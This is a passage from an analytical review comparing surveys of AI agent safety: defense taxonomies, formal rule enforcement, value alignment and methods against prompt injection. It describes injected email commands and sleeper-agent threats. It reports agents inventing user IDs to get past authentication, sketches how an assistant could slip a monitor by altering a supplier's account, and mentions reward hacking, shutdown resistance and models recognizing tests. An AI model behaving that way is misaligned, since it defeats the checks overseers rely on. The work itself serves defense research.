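Three of the fifteen types on the list, including regulation, have no matching entry in the table, and three entries in the table have no type of their own on the list. Some of these differences may only be changes of name, since human approval could count as a kind of audit. Even so, the table's categories aren't exactly the ones Chu fixed in advance.

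Both versions include work on alignment, which the table by Kim and colleagues mostly leaves out, but Chu spreads it over three layers. Layer 1 covers safety training, and layer 2 covers reward hacking and sleeper agents. Layer 7 covers alignment drift and the "agentic insider threat", a model that learned a subtly wrong goal in training and behaves well until it meets an unfamiliar situation. Interpretability tools appear at layers 2 and 7. A developer looking for ways to keep a model from pursuing the wrong goal therefore has to read three chapters.

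Sorting by delay also suits defenses less well than attacks. Chu lists safety training only as a defense against instant attacks, but the effects of training last across sessions. A model that has learned to ignore commands in emails might also ignore such a command when it retrieves one from memory weeks later.

### Which cells have no defense

The survey's abstract reports seven cells without a defense, but a passage in the methods chapter lists only four. The table of defenses supports the count of seven. It lists only defenses against instant attacks at layer 1, which leaves three cells empty. Layers 4 and 5 have no defenses against open-ended attacks, and layer 6 has none against cross-session or open-ended attacks. The four cells in the methods chapter are among these seven: cross-session at layer 1, open-ended at layer 4, and both cross-session and open-ended at layer 6. That passage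 discusses what newer papers left unchanged, so it is best read as a partial list.

At least four of the seven empty cells in Chu's survey have documented attacks, not three as Chu counts. Chu names the open-ended cells at layers 4 and 5 and the cross-session cell at layer 6, but also reports that backdoor papers raised the number of papers in the open-ended cell at layer 1 from two to six. Six of the seven empty cells contain papers of some kind.

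The count of seven empty cells depends heavily on two rows of the table, interpretability and human approval. Chu recommends interpretability methods that examine a model's weights as a defense against sleeper agents, and listing those methods at layer 1 as well would reduce the count to four. But Chu also writes that in practice these tools barely work beyond instant threats, and that human approval is a procedure rather than a technical mechanism. Limiting interpretability to instant threats and removing human approval would raise the count to ten. Elsewhere, Chu describes the open-ended cell at layer 7 as having no defense, although the table lists two types there.

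### The non-transferability theorem

Chu argues for protecting every layer with a theorem: a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Let $X_i$ be the data at layer $i$, such as the text of tool results at layer 4. The theorem makes two assumptions. The defense $d$ is "pure", which means that its alerts depend only on $X_i$. The attack $a$ is "localized" at another layer $j$, which means that the data at every layer except $j$ keep the same distribution as without the attack. The proof then takes one step:

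$$X_i \mid a \;\overset{d}{=}\; X_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr[d \text{ alerts} \mid a] = \Pr[d \text{ alerts}]$$

The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". If an attack doesn't change a detector's input, the detector raises alerts as often with the attack as without it.

Chu also defines the layers as disjoint, so that no data belong to two of them. The theorem doesn't follow from this definition, because separate data can still influence each other. For example, a note in the email assistant's memory is separate from a payment order, but it can determine which account the order pays. In the main text, Chu argues directly from disjointness that a payload at one layer causes no observable change at another, which is invalid for the same reason. In the appendix, Chu repairs the proof by assuming that nothing changes at the other layers. The proof then no longer needs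 disjointness, and the theorem adds little to the assumption.

Suppose a check at layer 4 flags every payment to an account the user hasn't approved, and it normally flags 2% of payments to a supplier. An attacker plants a false account number in memory. Once the assistant starts using that number, the check flags every payment to the supplier. The attack began at layer 3, but a control that reads only layer 4 detects it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attack wasn't localized. But an attacker who wants money must eventually change a payment, so the theorem covers such an attack only while the false number sits unused in memory.

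Some of Chu's own advice relies on effects between layers. The survey points out that an agent's tool permissions limit the harm from a jailbreak, so a control at layer 4 helps against an attack on layer 1 without detecting anything. The main text states that a control at the wrong layer can neither detect nor block an attack, but the appendix version of that claim covers only alerts.

The layers also probably overlap. When the email assistant opens a message, the text arrives as a tool result at layer 4. The model processes it as tokens, which Chu assigns to layer 1. The text may then shape a plan at layer 2 and end up in memory at layer 3. A filter could find a command hidden in the message at several of these layers.

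The theorem covers only pure defenses, which read from a single layer, so controls that span layers can avoid its limits. They still have to read some data that the attack changes. Ten detectors that all miss this data are no better than one. Chu considers the restriction to pure defenses minor because most deployed defenses are of this kind. But five of the fifteen entries in the table of defenses already cover two layers, and the labels in information-flow control can follow text from an email into memory and on to a payment.

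*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) sets out a four-layer framework for testing agents. Its principle, more modest than Chu's theorem, is that a security test is valid only if it can produce enough evidence for the property being tested. A scan of version numbers can reveal outdated software but can't show whether an agent leaks its instructions, and one failed jailbreak doesn't prove that a model resists jailbreaks in general. The principle keeps the useful part of Chu's theorem, that a check can't find what its data don't reveal, without assuming that attacks stay within one layer.

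## Sorting by the values or rules an agent should follow

A check on an agent needs a standard for deciding which actions are wrong. The surveys discussed so far mostly take that standard for granted and sort attacks or defenses, but two others start from the standard itself. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) arranges human values by how widely they apply. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) starts from precise safety rules and examines how people write, check and enforce them. Someone using the first approach might check whether the email assistant treats suppliers fairly, while someone using the second might check whether it ever pays a new recipient without approval.

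### Values at three levels

Zeng and colleagues reviewed more than 200 publications and divided values into three levels, with higher levels constraining lower ones. The last column of the table shows how many datasets they list for each level.

| Level | Scope | Example value | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | Universal ethics | Respect for privacy | 40, including BBQ (social bias) |
| Meso | A nation, industry or culture | The EU's legal protection of privacy and dignity | 11, including KorNAT (South Korea) |
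| Micro | An organization and its tasks | In personnel work, people can opt out of automated analysis | 2, LaWGPT (law) and German Credit Data (lending) |

They exclude the values of individuals, so the preferences of the person who uses an email assistant have no level.

The survey also sorts applications from general to specific and matches them to the levels. A general-purpose agent has to respect macro values, one built for a single country or industry has to respect meso values as well, and one built for a single company has to respect all three. This matching works better for designing agents than for using them. A general email assistant may not be built for any particular country, but it still has to follow EU privacy law when someone in the EU uses it.

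The levels describe how widely a value applies, not its subject. Fairness, privacy and transparency are macro principles, but they also make up most of the micro examples, such as the drug company AstraZeneca's ethics principles. So knowing that a method promotes fairness isn't enough to tell which level it belongs to.

The datasets show the same difficulty. Ten of the 43 count at two levels. BBQ is listed as macro, but its Chinese counterpart, CBBQ, is listed as meso. Zeng and colleagues use Hofstede's cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, to describe the cultural part of the meso level, yet they list a dataset named after those dimensions only under macro. They acknowledge that many macro datasets rest mainly on Western norms. Some of the values the table counts as universal may therefore be Western.

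### One training method for every level

According to its abstract, the survey maps alignment methods to the three levels. The chapter on methods uses a different order: pretraining, post-training, agent design, multi-agent systems, and data and feedback. The chapter doesn't assign any method to a level.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main post-training methods, shows why that would be hard. Annotators compare two answers to the same request, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual loss for one comparison is

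$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other answer and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

This formula is the same for values at every level, and only the comparisons change. To teach the email assistant a macro value, annotators could prefer an honest reply to a misleading one. For a meso value, they could prefer the reply that complies with national privacy law. For a micro value, they could prefer the reply that asks a second employee to approve a large payment, as company policy requires. The level may still affect which method is practical. A single company is unlikely to have thousands of comparisons about its payment policy, so it might write the policy into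 a prompt instead.

The levels therefore separate goals better than they separate methods. Developers need to know both, but sorting only by method leaves the goals unclear. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* that most surveys of agents group methods by planning, memory or action without specifying which aspect of performance each group should improve.

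The method categories also overlap. Human feedback and the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude each appear under both post-training and data. Self-Refine, an inference-time method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, appears under post-training although it involves no training.

### Values among several agents

Zeng and colleagues give more attention to groups of agents than most surveys of values do. Besides debate, they describe methods in which cooperating agents take different roles and point out one another's mistakes, and methods in which supervising agents check the work of those below them. They present debate mainly as a way to reduce errors, but in experiments by Liu and colleagues, debate made some unauthorized actions more common.

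Agents that each have good values can still produce a bad result as a group. Suppose ten assistants in one company each pay a supplier early to earn a discount. Each payment saves the company money, but together the payments overdraw its account. Zeng and colleagues propose using game theory to study such conflicts and to design incentives that prevent them. They treat agents as fully rational, which is a strong assumption for models that sometimes abandon a correct answer after reading what other agents wrote.

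The survey also compares two ways of organizing agents. In a centralized system, developers can concentrate on the values of the agent in charge, but its errors reach every agent that follows its orders. In a decentralized system, one bad agent does less damage, but coordination takes more effort and responsibility is harder to trace. These predictions come from management theory, and the survey presents them as directions for research rather than tested results.

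### One rule in three stages

Dantas and colleagues followed PRISMA 2020, a set of guidelines for reporting systematic reviews. They screened 71 records and kept 38 studies, which they sorted mainly by stage:

- **Specification** turns what people want into a formal rule, $\varphi$.
- **Verification** determines whether a plan $\pi$, a finite sequence of actions, satisfies the rule. The notation for this is $\pi \models \varphi$.
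- **Enforcement** is the response when a plan or action breaks the rule.

Two further labels record when a check takes place (before, during or after a run) and what kind of mathematics it uses, if any.

Take the rule "never pay a new recipient without approval". In temporal logic, the most common language for such rules in the survey, one version for each recipient $r$ is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{pay}_r \wedge \text{new}_r \Rightarrow \text{approved}_r\big)$$

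$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step". Whenever the assistant pays $r$ and $r$ is new, someone must already have approved $r$. A small change produces a very different rule:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{pay}_r \wedge \text{new}_r \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{approved}_r\big)$$

$\mathbf{F}$ means "now or later", so the assistant may pay first and ask afterwards. Both formulas are grammatically correct, and a verifier would correctly check either one.

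Dantas and colleagues' first main finding is that specification is the bottleneck, because language models often write formal specifications that don't match the intended meaning. On a benchmark called Planetarium, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do much better. Translation into temporal logic was more accurate in a separate test, rising from 44.4% to about 86% when users could clarify their meaning. Whatever the error rate, proving that a plan follows the wrong rule gives false assurance.

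Once the rule is right, a verifier can check a plan before the assistant acts. It would accept a plan that reads the invoice, asks the user and pays only if the user says yes, but reject one that pays before asking. AgentProof similarly checks agents whose possible steps form a fixed graph. It tested 18 such workflows, and 55% failed a policy requiring a person's approval. It can check graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second.

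Most agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check in advance. The number of possible states also grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Dantas and colleagues report that verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while software tasks can take more than 100. They also find that no approach has all five properties they look for: soundness (plans that pass satisfy the rule), completeness (the check covers the whole plan), scalability, rules that match what people meant, and agents that still do their work.

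Rules are often enforced one action at a time. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) introduces AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules, which divides each one into a trigger, a condition and a response. For the email assistant, the trigger would be a payment, the condition a recipient who isn't on the approved list, and the response a request for confirmation.

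Dantas and colleagues call this kind of runtime monitoring the most mature form of enforcement. In one study of household agents, a monitor called ProbGuard, which estimates the chance of a future violation, reduced unsafe behavior by about 65% while the agents completed 80.4% of their tasks. According to the survey, runtime guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. A single-step check is enough to prevent violations of the payment rule if the monitor has correct information about who is new and who has approval, but it doesn't ensure that the assistant pays the right invoice.

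### Safe actions and safely completed tasks

That difference is the gap in task-level guarantees that Dantas and colleagues identify. Their measure of it is the safe success rate:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{\text{tasks completed correctly without breaking the rule}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

A monitor that blocks every payment prevents every forbidden payment, but its safe success rate on payment tasks is zero.

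The main evidence comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The enforcement system intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The models often invented user IDs to get around the authentication step. The email assistant could do something similar by entering a new account number in an existing supplier's record, so that the recipient does not look new.

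The explanations of this result call for different remedies. Sah and colleagues link the invented identifiers to tasks that agents completed unsafely, which suggests that the monitor missed violations. If so, a better check on identifiers would help. Dantas and colleagues describe agents that keep inventing identifiers and getting blocked until the task stalls. These agents also need a permitted way to finish the task. The low success rate doesn't by itself show that blocking caused the failures, because small models may fail many of these tasks even without a monitor.

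Other systems have done much better. Agent-C changes the model's output as the model writes it, replacing a forbidden tool call with an allowed one. With GPT-5 on retail and airline tasks, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Dantas and colleagues note that Agent-C's developers didn't report a safe success rate. But if no run broke a rule, every successful task was also safe, so the rate was probably close to 70%. Nguyen's *VerAct* reports 80.1% success and no violations over 28,080 runs in which a separate symbolic program checked the model's proposed actions. The effect of enforcement on task success therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, the task and what happens after a block.

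Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of nine principal claims with GRADE, a scale from medical research. Seven received the lowest rating, including the one about Sah and colleagues' result. They still conclude that no system offers a formal guarantee for whole tasks. To close this gap, they recommend rules that consider the agent's goal, checks of identifiers against real records, and a way to find a safe alternative plan after a violation.

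### Systems that cover several stages

Dantas and colleagues give a study two stage labels only if it both proposes a specification and separately verifies or enforces it. They found one such study, on Constitutional AI, where the written principles are the specification and training enforces them. Six of the 38 studies are background works outside the three stages. The other 32 have 33 labels, or 1.03 per study, the lowest ratio of any survey discussed so far.

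The labeling rule keeps this ratio low. *VeriGuard* describes a system that writes a policy, checks it against safety requirements and then checks each of the agent's actions. For the payment rule, it would write code that looks up the recipient and the approval, prove that the code meets the requirement, and run it before every payment. Dantas and colleagues list VeriGuard only under verification, although it clearly both verifies and enforces. The labeling rule does not cover that combination. VeriGuard arguably proposes no specification, because the safety requirements exist beforehand.

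AgentSpec and Agent-C also let developers write rules, which the systems then enforce, but both are listed only under enforcement. Giving VeriGuard three labels and these two systems two each would raise the ratio to 1.16. The extra labels would be more useful than a tidy count to a developer who wants one system for the whole process.

The verification category is also broader than its definition. Four of its 15 studies are benchmarks, which measure how well models or agents perform overall. Without them, verification has 11 studies and enforcement has 10, which leaves little support for the survey's claim that enforcement is relatively neglected.

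Three of the review's authors later tested how consistently they chose studies. They screened 37 records from a repeated search and reached a kappa of 0.81, using a version of the statistic for more than two raters. This is good agreement on which studies belong in the review, but they didn't test whether they would put those studies in the same stages. They also found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed, including the one on ShieldAgent, and unanimously rejected three that it had included.

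### Broad values and checkable rules

The two surveys have opposite strengths. Zeng and colleagues can include almost any value people care about, but many of these values are hard to check. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* that human values are complex, diverse and abstract. For example, "Treat suppliers fairly" is a reasonable instruction, but people can disagree about whether a particular email follows it.

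A developer could replace an instruction to treat suppliers fairly with "pay invoices in order of their due dates", which a program can check. The assistant could still follow that rule while answering one supplier's complaints and ignoring another's. To measure how much a formal language leaves out, Dantas and colleagues propose calculating the share of a deployment's safety requirements that it can express. They found no study that consistently reported this share together with the safe success rate and the delay that checking adds, so it is unclear how much of what people want these systems can cover.

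Zeng and colleagues' datasets cover more values but provide weaker evidence about behavior. All 43 use question formats such as multiple choice, ratings or open-ended answers. An assistant may answer a question about fairness well and still act unfairly, just as a model that refuses a request in chat may carry it out when it has tools. Zeng and colleagues recognize this limit and recommend adding simulations and tests of agents' decisions.

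The payment rule counts as a micro value in one scheme and a formal specification in the other. Narrow values like this are often the easiest to turn into rules, but the micro level has only two datasets. Zeng and colleagues say much of the relevant data is private and urge companies to share what they can. Dantas and colleagues suggest using language models to extract rules from regulations and having experts review the results. That could make some meso values checkable too.

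Neither survey has a category for sandboxing, information-flow control or identity management. Zeng and colleagues also have no category for permissions or human approval of individual actions, and they treat memory as a way to keep an agent's behavior consistent rather than as something an attacker might corrupt. Dantas and colleagues cover approval steps, filters and some safety training, but have no category for interpretability.

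Dantas and colleagues include neither CaMeL nor FIDES among their 38 studies, although both systems check an agent's tool calls against written policies and seem to fall within the review's scope. The omission may be due to the search terms, which focused on formal verification, temporal logic and a few named systems. Such a search could easily miss papers that describe similar checks in computer security terms. Dantas and colleagues observe that researchers in formal methods, alignment and security rarely engage with one another's work.

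## Where the same method lands in different surveys

Surveys can label the same method so differently that a reader may not recognize it from one survey to the next. For example, Yu and colleagues describe StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, as a filter, while Kim and colleagues describe it as a way to harden the model. Comparing how several surveys classify a few methods shows which differences are real disagreements and which come from dividing the same material differently.

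The table shows where three surveys place six methods. GuardAgent and ShieldAgent are agents that check another agent's actions. FIDES is the Microsoft system that labels data by origin and secrecy. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to prioritize instructions according to their source. "Absent" means the survey doesn't cite the method.

| Method | Yu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Shahriar and colleagues |
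|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Brain: single-model filter | Model hardening | Structured queries |
| GuardAgent | Brain: single-model filter; tools; environment: healthcare | Output guardrail | Runtime protection; monitoring by a second language model |
| FIDES | Absent | Information-flow control; privilege separation; human approval (text only) | Secure by design; capability-scoped execution; formal verification |
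| ShieldAgent | Absent | Formal verification; output guardrail (text only) | Secure by design; formal verification; defense after reasoning starts |
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Absent | Model hardening | Secure by design; base-model alignment |
| Human approval | No category | Human-in-the-loop validation | Runtime protection; human in the loop |

The surveys by Kim and colleagues and by Shahriar and colleagues cover all six methods. Both put GuardAgent and human approval under the broad heading "runtime protection", and FIDES and ShieldAgent under "secure by design". They use the same name for the specific mechanism only for ShieldAgent and human approval. FIDES and ShieldAgent are missing from TrustAgent, the survey by Yu and colleagues, because they appeared after it. Instruction-hierarchy training is also missing, but timing doesn't explain this, since the method dates from 2024.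 TrustAgent's references include a study of human oversight, but none of its types of defense involves a person's approval.

The entries in the last column are long because Shahriar and colleagues group the same literature by the sections of their chapter, by ten strategies, by six "trust boundaries" (the points at which a defense can intervene) and by whether a defense acts before or after the agent starts reasoning. Each method in the table appears at most once in each grouping, so the long entries are not double counts. The groupings also differ in what they cover. The six trust boundaries include human approval and training the acting model, while the ten strategies have no heading for either.

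### StruQ: an input format and a retrained model

A language model ordinarily receives instructions and data as one piece of text. If the email assistant's developer writes "Summarize this invoice" and the invoice contains "Forward the bank statement", the model has no reliable way to tell which sentence is its task. StruQ, short for "structured queries", addresses this in four steps:

1. Developers fine-tune the model on examples that keep the instruction and the data in separate fields, divided by reserved markers.
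2. Some examples have an extra instruction in the data field, and the correct answer ignores it.
3. When the application runs, an ordinary program puts the real instruction in one field and the invoice in the other.
4. The program deletes any reserved markers from the invoice, so that an attacker can't fake the start of a new instruction.

An unprotected model $M$ with weights $\theta$ answers an instruction $p$ and data $d$ that the application has simply joined together:

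$$y = M(p \oplus d;\theta)$$

StruQ changes both the input and the weights:

$$y = M(F(p,d);\theta')$$

Here $F$ is the program that formats and cleans the input, and $\theta'$ are the retrained weights. Both are needed because the retraining teaches the model to treat the markers as a boundary, and the program removes an attacker's copies of the markers, which the model could otherwise treat as real.

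The label "model hardening" describes $\theta'$. In their text, Kim and colleagues mention only StruQ's fine-tuning. They discuss structured input formats separately, under input guardrails, with a different work as the example. "Single-model filter" and "structured queries" describe $F$. Each label therefore covers about half of the method.

A survey that describes only one half of StruQ can mislead developers. Someone who reads that StruQ is a filter might expect to add it to an assistant built on a closed model, but StruQ also requires access to the model's training. If the survey says only that StruQ hardens the model, a developer might fine-tune the model and leave the application unchanged, which would let attackers forge the markers that separate instructions from data.

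### How the other three methods work

**Instruction-hierarchy training**, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024, teaches a model to rank instructions by the role of the message they arrive in. The developer's system message outranks the user's messages, which outrank tool results such as the text of an email. In training examples where the instructions are compatible, such as a developer's request for short answers and a user's request for a summary, the model learns to follow both. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

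This method also depends on the scaffold, which is outside the model, to give each message the right role. Shahriar and colleagues note that the component that runs an agent often rewrites the user's request and places it in the system prompt. The model then gives the user's words the authority of a developer's. In the web-agent experiment by Chiang and colleagues, turning off this rewriting restored clear refusals in 13.3% of runs. The term "model hardening" omits this dependence, much as it omits StruQ's program.

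**GuardAgent** receives safety rules, a description of the agent it protects, and a record of that agent's input and planned output. A language model uses similar past cases to break the check into steps, then turns the steps into code. GuardAgent runs the code and allows or denies the action based on the result. For the email assistant, the code might look up a payment's recipient in a list of approved suppliers. Shahriar and colleagues report that GuardAgent uses 6,116 tokens and takes 6.3 seconds per task, so a developer might reserve such a check for payments and deletions.

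**ShieldAgent** extracts checkable rules from policy documents in advance and groups them by the kind of action they govern. When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and gathers evidence on each, for instance by searching the agent's earlier steps or running code. It combines the weighted rules into an estimate of how likely the action is to be safe, then gives a verdict and names any rules the action would break.

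### Why the labels differ

Some of the differences arise because methods have several parts, and even a single survey can treat such methods inconsistently. Kim and colleagues list FIDES under both of its main mechanisms. They list StruQ, which also has two parts, only once, though they could also have included it under input guardrails.

If a survey allows only one label per paper, a method that combines several techniques has to be classified by whichever is judged primary, and that choice can affect the findings. In one analysis, Shahriar and colleagues give each of 81 defense papers one primary mechanism and one primary attack type. Among the 30 papers on injection attacks, structured queries are the most common mechanism, with eight papers, followed by capability-scoped execution (giving an agent only the permissions a task needs), with seven. Relabeling one paper that combines structured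 queries with another mechanism could erase that lead.

GuardAgent's labels differ because the surveys classify defenses by different criteria. Yu and colleagues classify them by the part of the agent they protect, and GuardAgent protects both the model and its tools. It has a third entry in their environment section, which is sorted by field of use. "Output guardrail" describes what GuardAgent inspects, and "monitoring by a second language model" describes what does the inspecting. These labels can all be true at once, so a reader can translate between them. A reader can also translate between "model hardening" and "base-model alignment", which both describe training the acting model to resist bad instructions.

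Other labels differ because the categories are vaguely defined. ShieldAgent checks proposed actions while an agent runs, as an output guardrail does, but it checks them against explicit rules, as formal verification does, and the definitions don't establish which feature matters more. The term "secure by design" is equally vague. Kim and colleagues use it for protections built into a system's architecture and limit it to privilege separation and formal verification. Shahriar and colleagues' section of that name also covers instruction-hierarchy training, prompts that keep changing, and traps for hostile agents.

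Even human approval is hard to classify. The only work that Kim and colleagues list for it uses machine learning to predict whether the user would approve an action, so that the agent asks less often. When the agent doesn't ask, the model's prediction replaces the user's decision. Shahriar and colleagues also use approval to measure an agent's independence. Their "Level 2" agents carry out parts of a task alone but need approval at critical points.

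Only two of the differences involve a category whose definition is wrong for the method:

- Yu and colleagues define a single-model filter as an external model that monitors the brain's inputs and outputs. StruQ has no external model. An ordinary program prepares the input, and the specially trained model is the brain itself.
- Shahriar and colleagues write that formal verification removes "probabilistic uncertainty" by enforcing deterministic rules. This is a fair description of the labels in FIDES, but ShieldAgent's verdict rests on an estimated probability.

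The second error could mislead a developer more, because it suggests that ShieldAgent offers a guarantee.

### Why labels per paper do not rank the surveys

The number of labels per paper doesn't necessarily show which surveys have the cleanest categories. Chu reports the number directly, Shahriar and colleagues report the totals needed to calculate it, and the numbers for the other surveys come from counting their entries.

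| Survey | What gets a label | Items | Labels | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dantas and colleagues | Studies, by stage | 32 | 33 | 1.03 |
| Yu and colleagues | Defenses, by part of the agent | 28 | 31 | 1.11 |
| Kim and colleagues | Example systems, by mechanism | 53 | 59 | 1.11 |
| Chu | Papers, by layer and delay | 116 | 144 | 1.24 |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Defense papers, by strategy | 92 | 212 | 2.30 |

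The surveys count different things, so a second label means something different in each.

The number of labels per paper also depends more on the rule for assigning them than on the papers themselves. When Shahriar and colleagues sort the same 92 papers by primary trust boundary, each paper gets exactly one label. The ratio of labels to papers falls from 2.30 to 1.00 because sorting this way records less about each paper.

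A low ratio of labels to methods can result from missing information. The table of defenses by Kim and colleagues has six labels for the five named methods compared here, or 1.2 per method. Adding the two categories that appear only in their text raises the ratio to 1.6, and also including StruQ's input format raises it to 1.8. These additions make the classification more accurate, even though a higher ratio counts as worse.

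### Recording attributes instead of one category

One remedy is to record several attributes of each method instead of looking for a single correct category. Three yes-or-no questions already separated training, inference and system-level control better than three labels did. The table applies five broader questions to the same six methods.

| Method | What does it change? | When does it act? | What does it inspect? | Who or what decides? | Which harm does it address? |
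|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Model weights and input format | In training and on every input | Outside text, for reserved markers | The acting model | Commands hidden in data |
| GuardAgent | Adds a second agent | Before an action | The request and the planned action | Code written by a language model | Breaches of safety or access rules |
| FIDES | Adds data labels and hides untrusted text from the planner | Before each tool call | Labels on data | Fixed rules, sometimes the user | Hidden commands and data leaks |
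| ShieldAgent | Adds a second agent | Before an action, with rules prepared earlier | The action and earlier steps | Weighted rules, using evidence from a model and code | Breaches of written policies |
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Model weights | In training | Roles of messages | The acting model | Lower-ranked instructions overriding higher-ranked ones |
| Human approval | Adds a pause | Before an action | A description of the action | A person | Any harm the person notices |

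The table's first column records both of StruQ's changes, so StruQ no longer has to be classified as either a filter or a form of hardening. The table also groups similar methods, such as GuardAgent and ShieldAgent. Kim and colleagues put these two in separate rows, although they differ mainly in how they prepare their rules and reach a verdict.

Selecting methods by their attributes reproduces many of the surveys' categories. The methods that change the model's weights are StruQ and instruction-hierarchy training, the two that Kim and colleagues call model hardening. The methods that add a second agent are GuardAgent and ShieldAgent but not StruQ, which shows the problem with calling StruQ a single-model filter.

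Developers may also have questions that they can't answer with any single set of categories. A company that can't retrain its model can rule out both methods that change the weights. Someone who doesn't trust the acting model to recognize an attack can limit the choice to methods in which something else decides whether to allow an action: GuardAgent, FIDES, ShieldAgent and human approval.

It is still debatable whether GuardAgent's code or the language model that wrote it makes the decision, so the table has only moved the ambiguity to another column. For StruQ, the table lists two changes and two times but doesn't show that the weights change in training and the format changes on every input. Giving each part its own row would fix this, but then the table would no longer have one row per method.

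### What the extra detail costs

The six methods needed 30 cells, several with two answers, where a simple classification would need six labels. A reader can remember that StruQ is "model hardening" much more easily than a row of five answers. Attributes also make poor chapter headings. If each of the five had only four possible values, there would be

$$4^5 = 1{,}024$$

combinations, far more than the number of defense papers in any of these surveys. Most combinations would be empty.

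The coding takes more work too. Shahriar and colleagues have released a table with 43 fields for their 274 papers, which shows what this approach involves. Seventeen fields apply to every paper, and the rest depend on whether a paper covers applications, threats or defenses:

$$17 \times 274 + 3 \times 113 + 15 \times 86 + 8 \times 123 = 7{,}271$$

There are more than 26 entries per paper, although some are blank or marked "unknown". Three authors each coded one area. For each area, a second author rechecked the coding and the third settled any differences. They allowed "unknown" rather than force papers into a category, as with the 12 threat papers that have no identifiable entry point for an attack.

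More fields also give coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agree on each of five attributes 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on the whole row only

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

of the time. But a disagreement about one attribute leaves the other four usable, whereas a disagreement about a single category leaves nothing. Separate fields also show which question causes the trouble. Shahriar and colleagues name two that call for judgment, one of which is the primary category of a defense that combines several mechanisms. Even with 43 fields, a request for one main label brings back the difficulty with StruQ.

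Xu and colleagues use a lighter approach for threats, giving each family one main mechanism and up to two others that make the threat worse. A similar rule for defenses could list StruQ mainly under model hardening and also under input formats. The main label would still be debatable, but readers would see both parts. A survey could use the main labels as headings and put the full set of attributes in a searchable table, so that only readers with a specific question need the extra detail.

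## Method families that most of the surveys leave out

A table of attributes describes only the methods that a survey already includes, so finding the missing ones requires a list from outside the surveys. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out research areas that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to choose. It groups technical safety research under risk assessment, development, control and, since 2026, societal resilience.

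### Six research areas as a yardstick

Six of the areas make a useful checklist for surveys of agents:

- Reward design and training in environments: developers decide what to reward while an agent practices. An email assistant rewarded for each invoice it marks as paid might learn to mark invoices without paying them, which is a form of reward hacking.
- Oversight of work that people can't easily check: weaker models, or people with help from models, judge the work of stronger ones.
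- Interpretability: researchers examine what a model computes internally.
- Correction and shutdown: an agent lets people stop it or change its goals.
- Evaluation before release: developers or outside testers look for dangerous abilities and tendencies.
- Incident response: people contain a failure, report it and learn from it.

The table applies the checklist to five surveys. "Yes" means a survey has a category for the area or treats it as a main topic. "Partly" means the survey covers some of the area or files its methods under another heading.

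| Area | Yu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Chu | Zeng and colleagues | Dantas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward design and training | Partly: new reward functions | No | Partly: safety training | Yes: human feedback | Partly: Constitutional AI |
| Oversight of hard-to-check work | Partly: debate | No | Partly: audits by several models | Partly: debate, supervising agents | No |
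| Interpretability | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Correction and shutdown | No | Partly: human approval | Partly: human approval | No | Partly: approval steps |
| Evaluation before release | Yes: benchmarks | No | Yes: benchmarks | Yes: datasets | Partly: benchmarks, under verification |
| Incident response | No | No | Partly: logs and audits | No | No |

Fourteen of the 30 cells are "no", and five are "yes". Chu's survey touches every area, though it has only about one paper for each type of defense. The survey by Kim and colleagues touches only one area. The result depends on which areas are on the checklist. Casper and Mindermann also list sandboxing, monitoring, agent identity and defenses against prompt injection, and a checklist of those four would favor the survey by Kim and colleagues.

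None of the five surveys has a category for correction and shutdown. The closest is human approval, which only determines whether a particular payment goes ahead and doesn't make an agent accept being switched off. Casper and Mindermann cite experiments on shutdown resistance as early evidence about one ability that could contribute to a loss of human control, but not as evidence that current models could escape control altogether.

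A security survey that omits the newer interpretability techniques may lose little of practical use today. Developers have begun to use interpretability to supplement alignment tests and to monitor models as they run, but Casper and Mindermann find it unclear how often the newer techniques outperform simpler ones.

The "yes" marks for evaluation, on the other hand, overstate how well the surveys cover it. A developer can learn from a list of benchmarks which tests exist, but deciding whether to release an agent also requires knowing how far to trust the results. Testers may miss a model's worst behavior, and some models recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, found so much of this recognition in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

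### Threats that need an attacker

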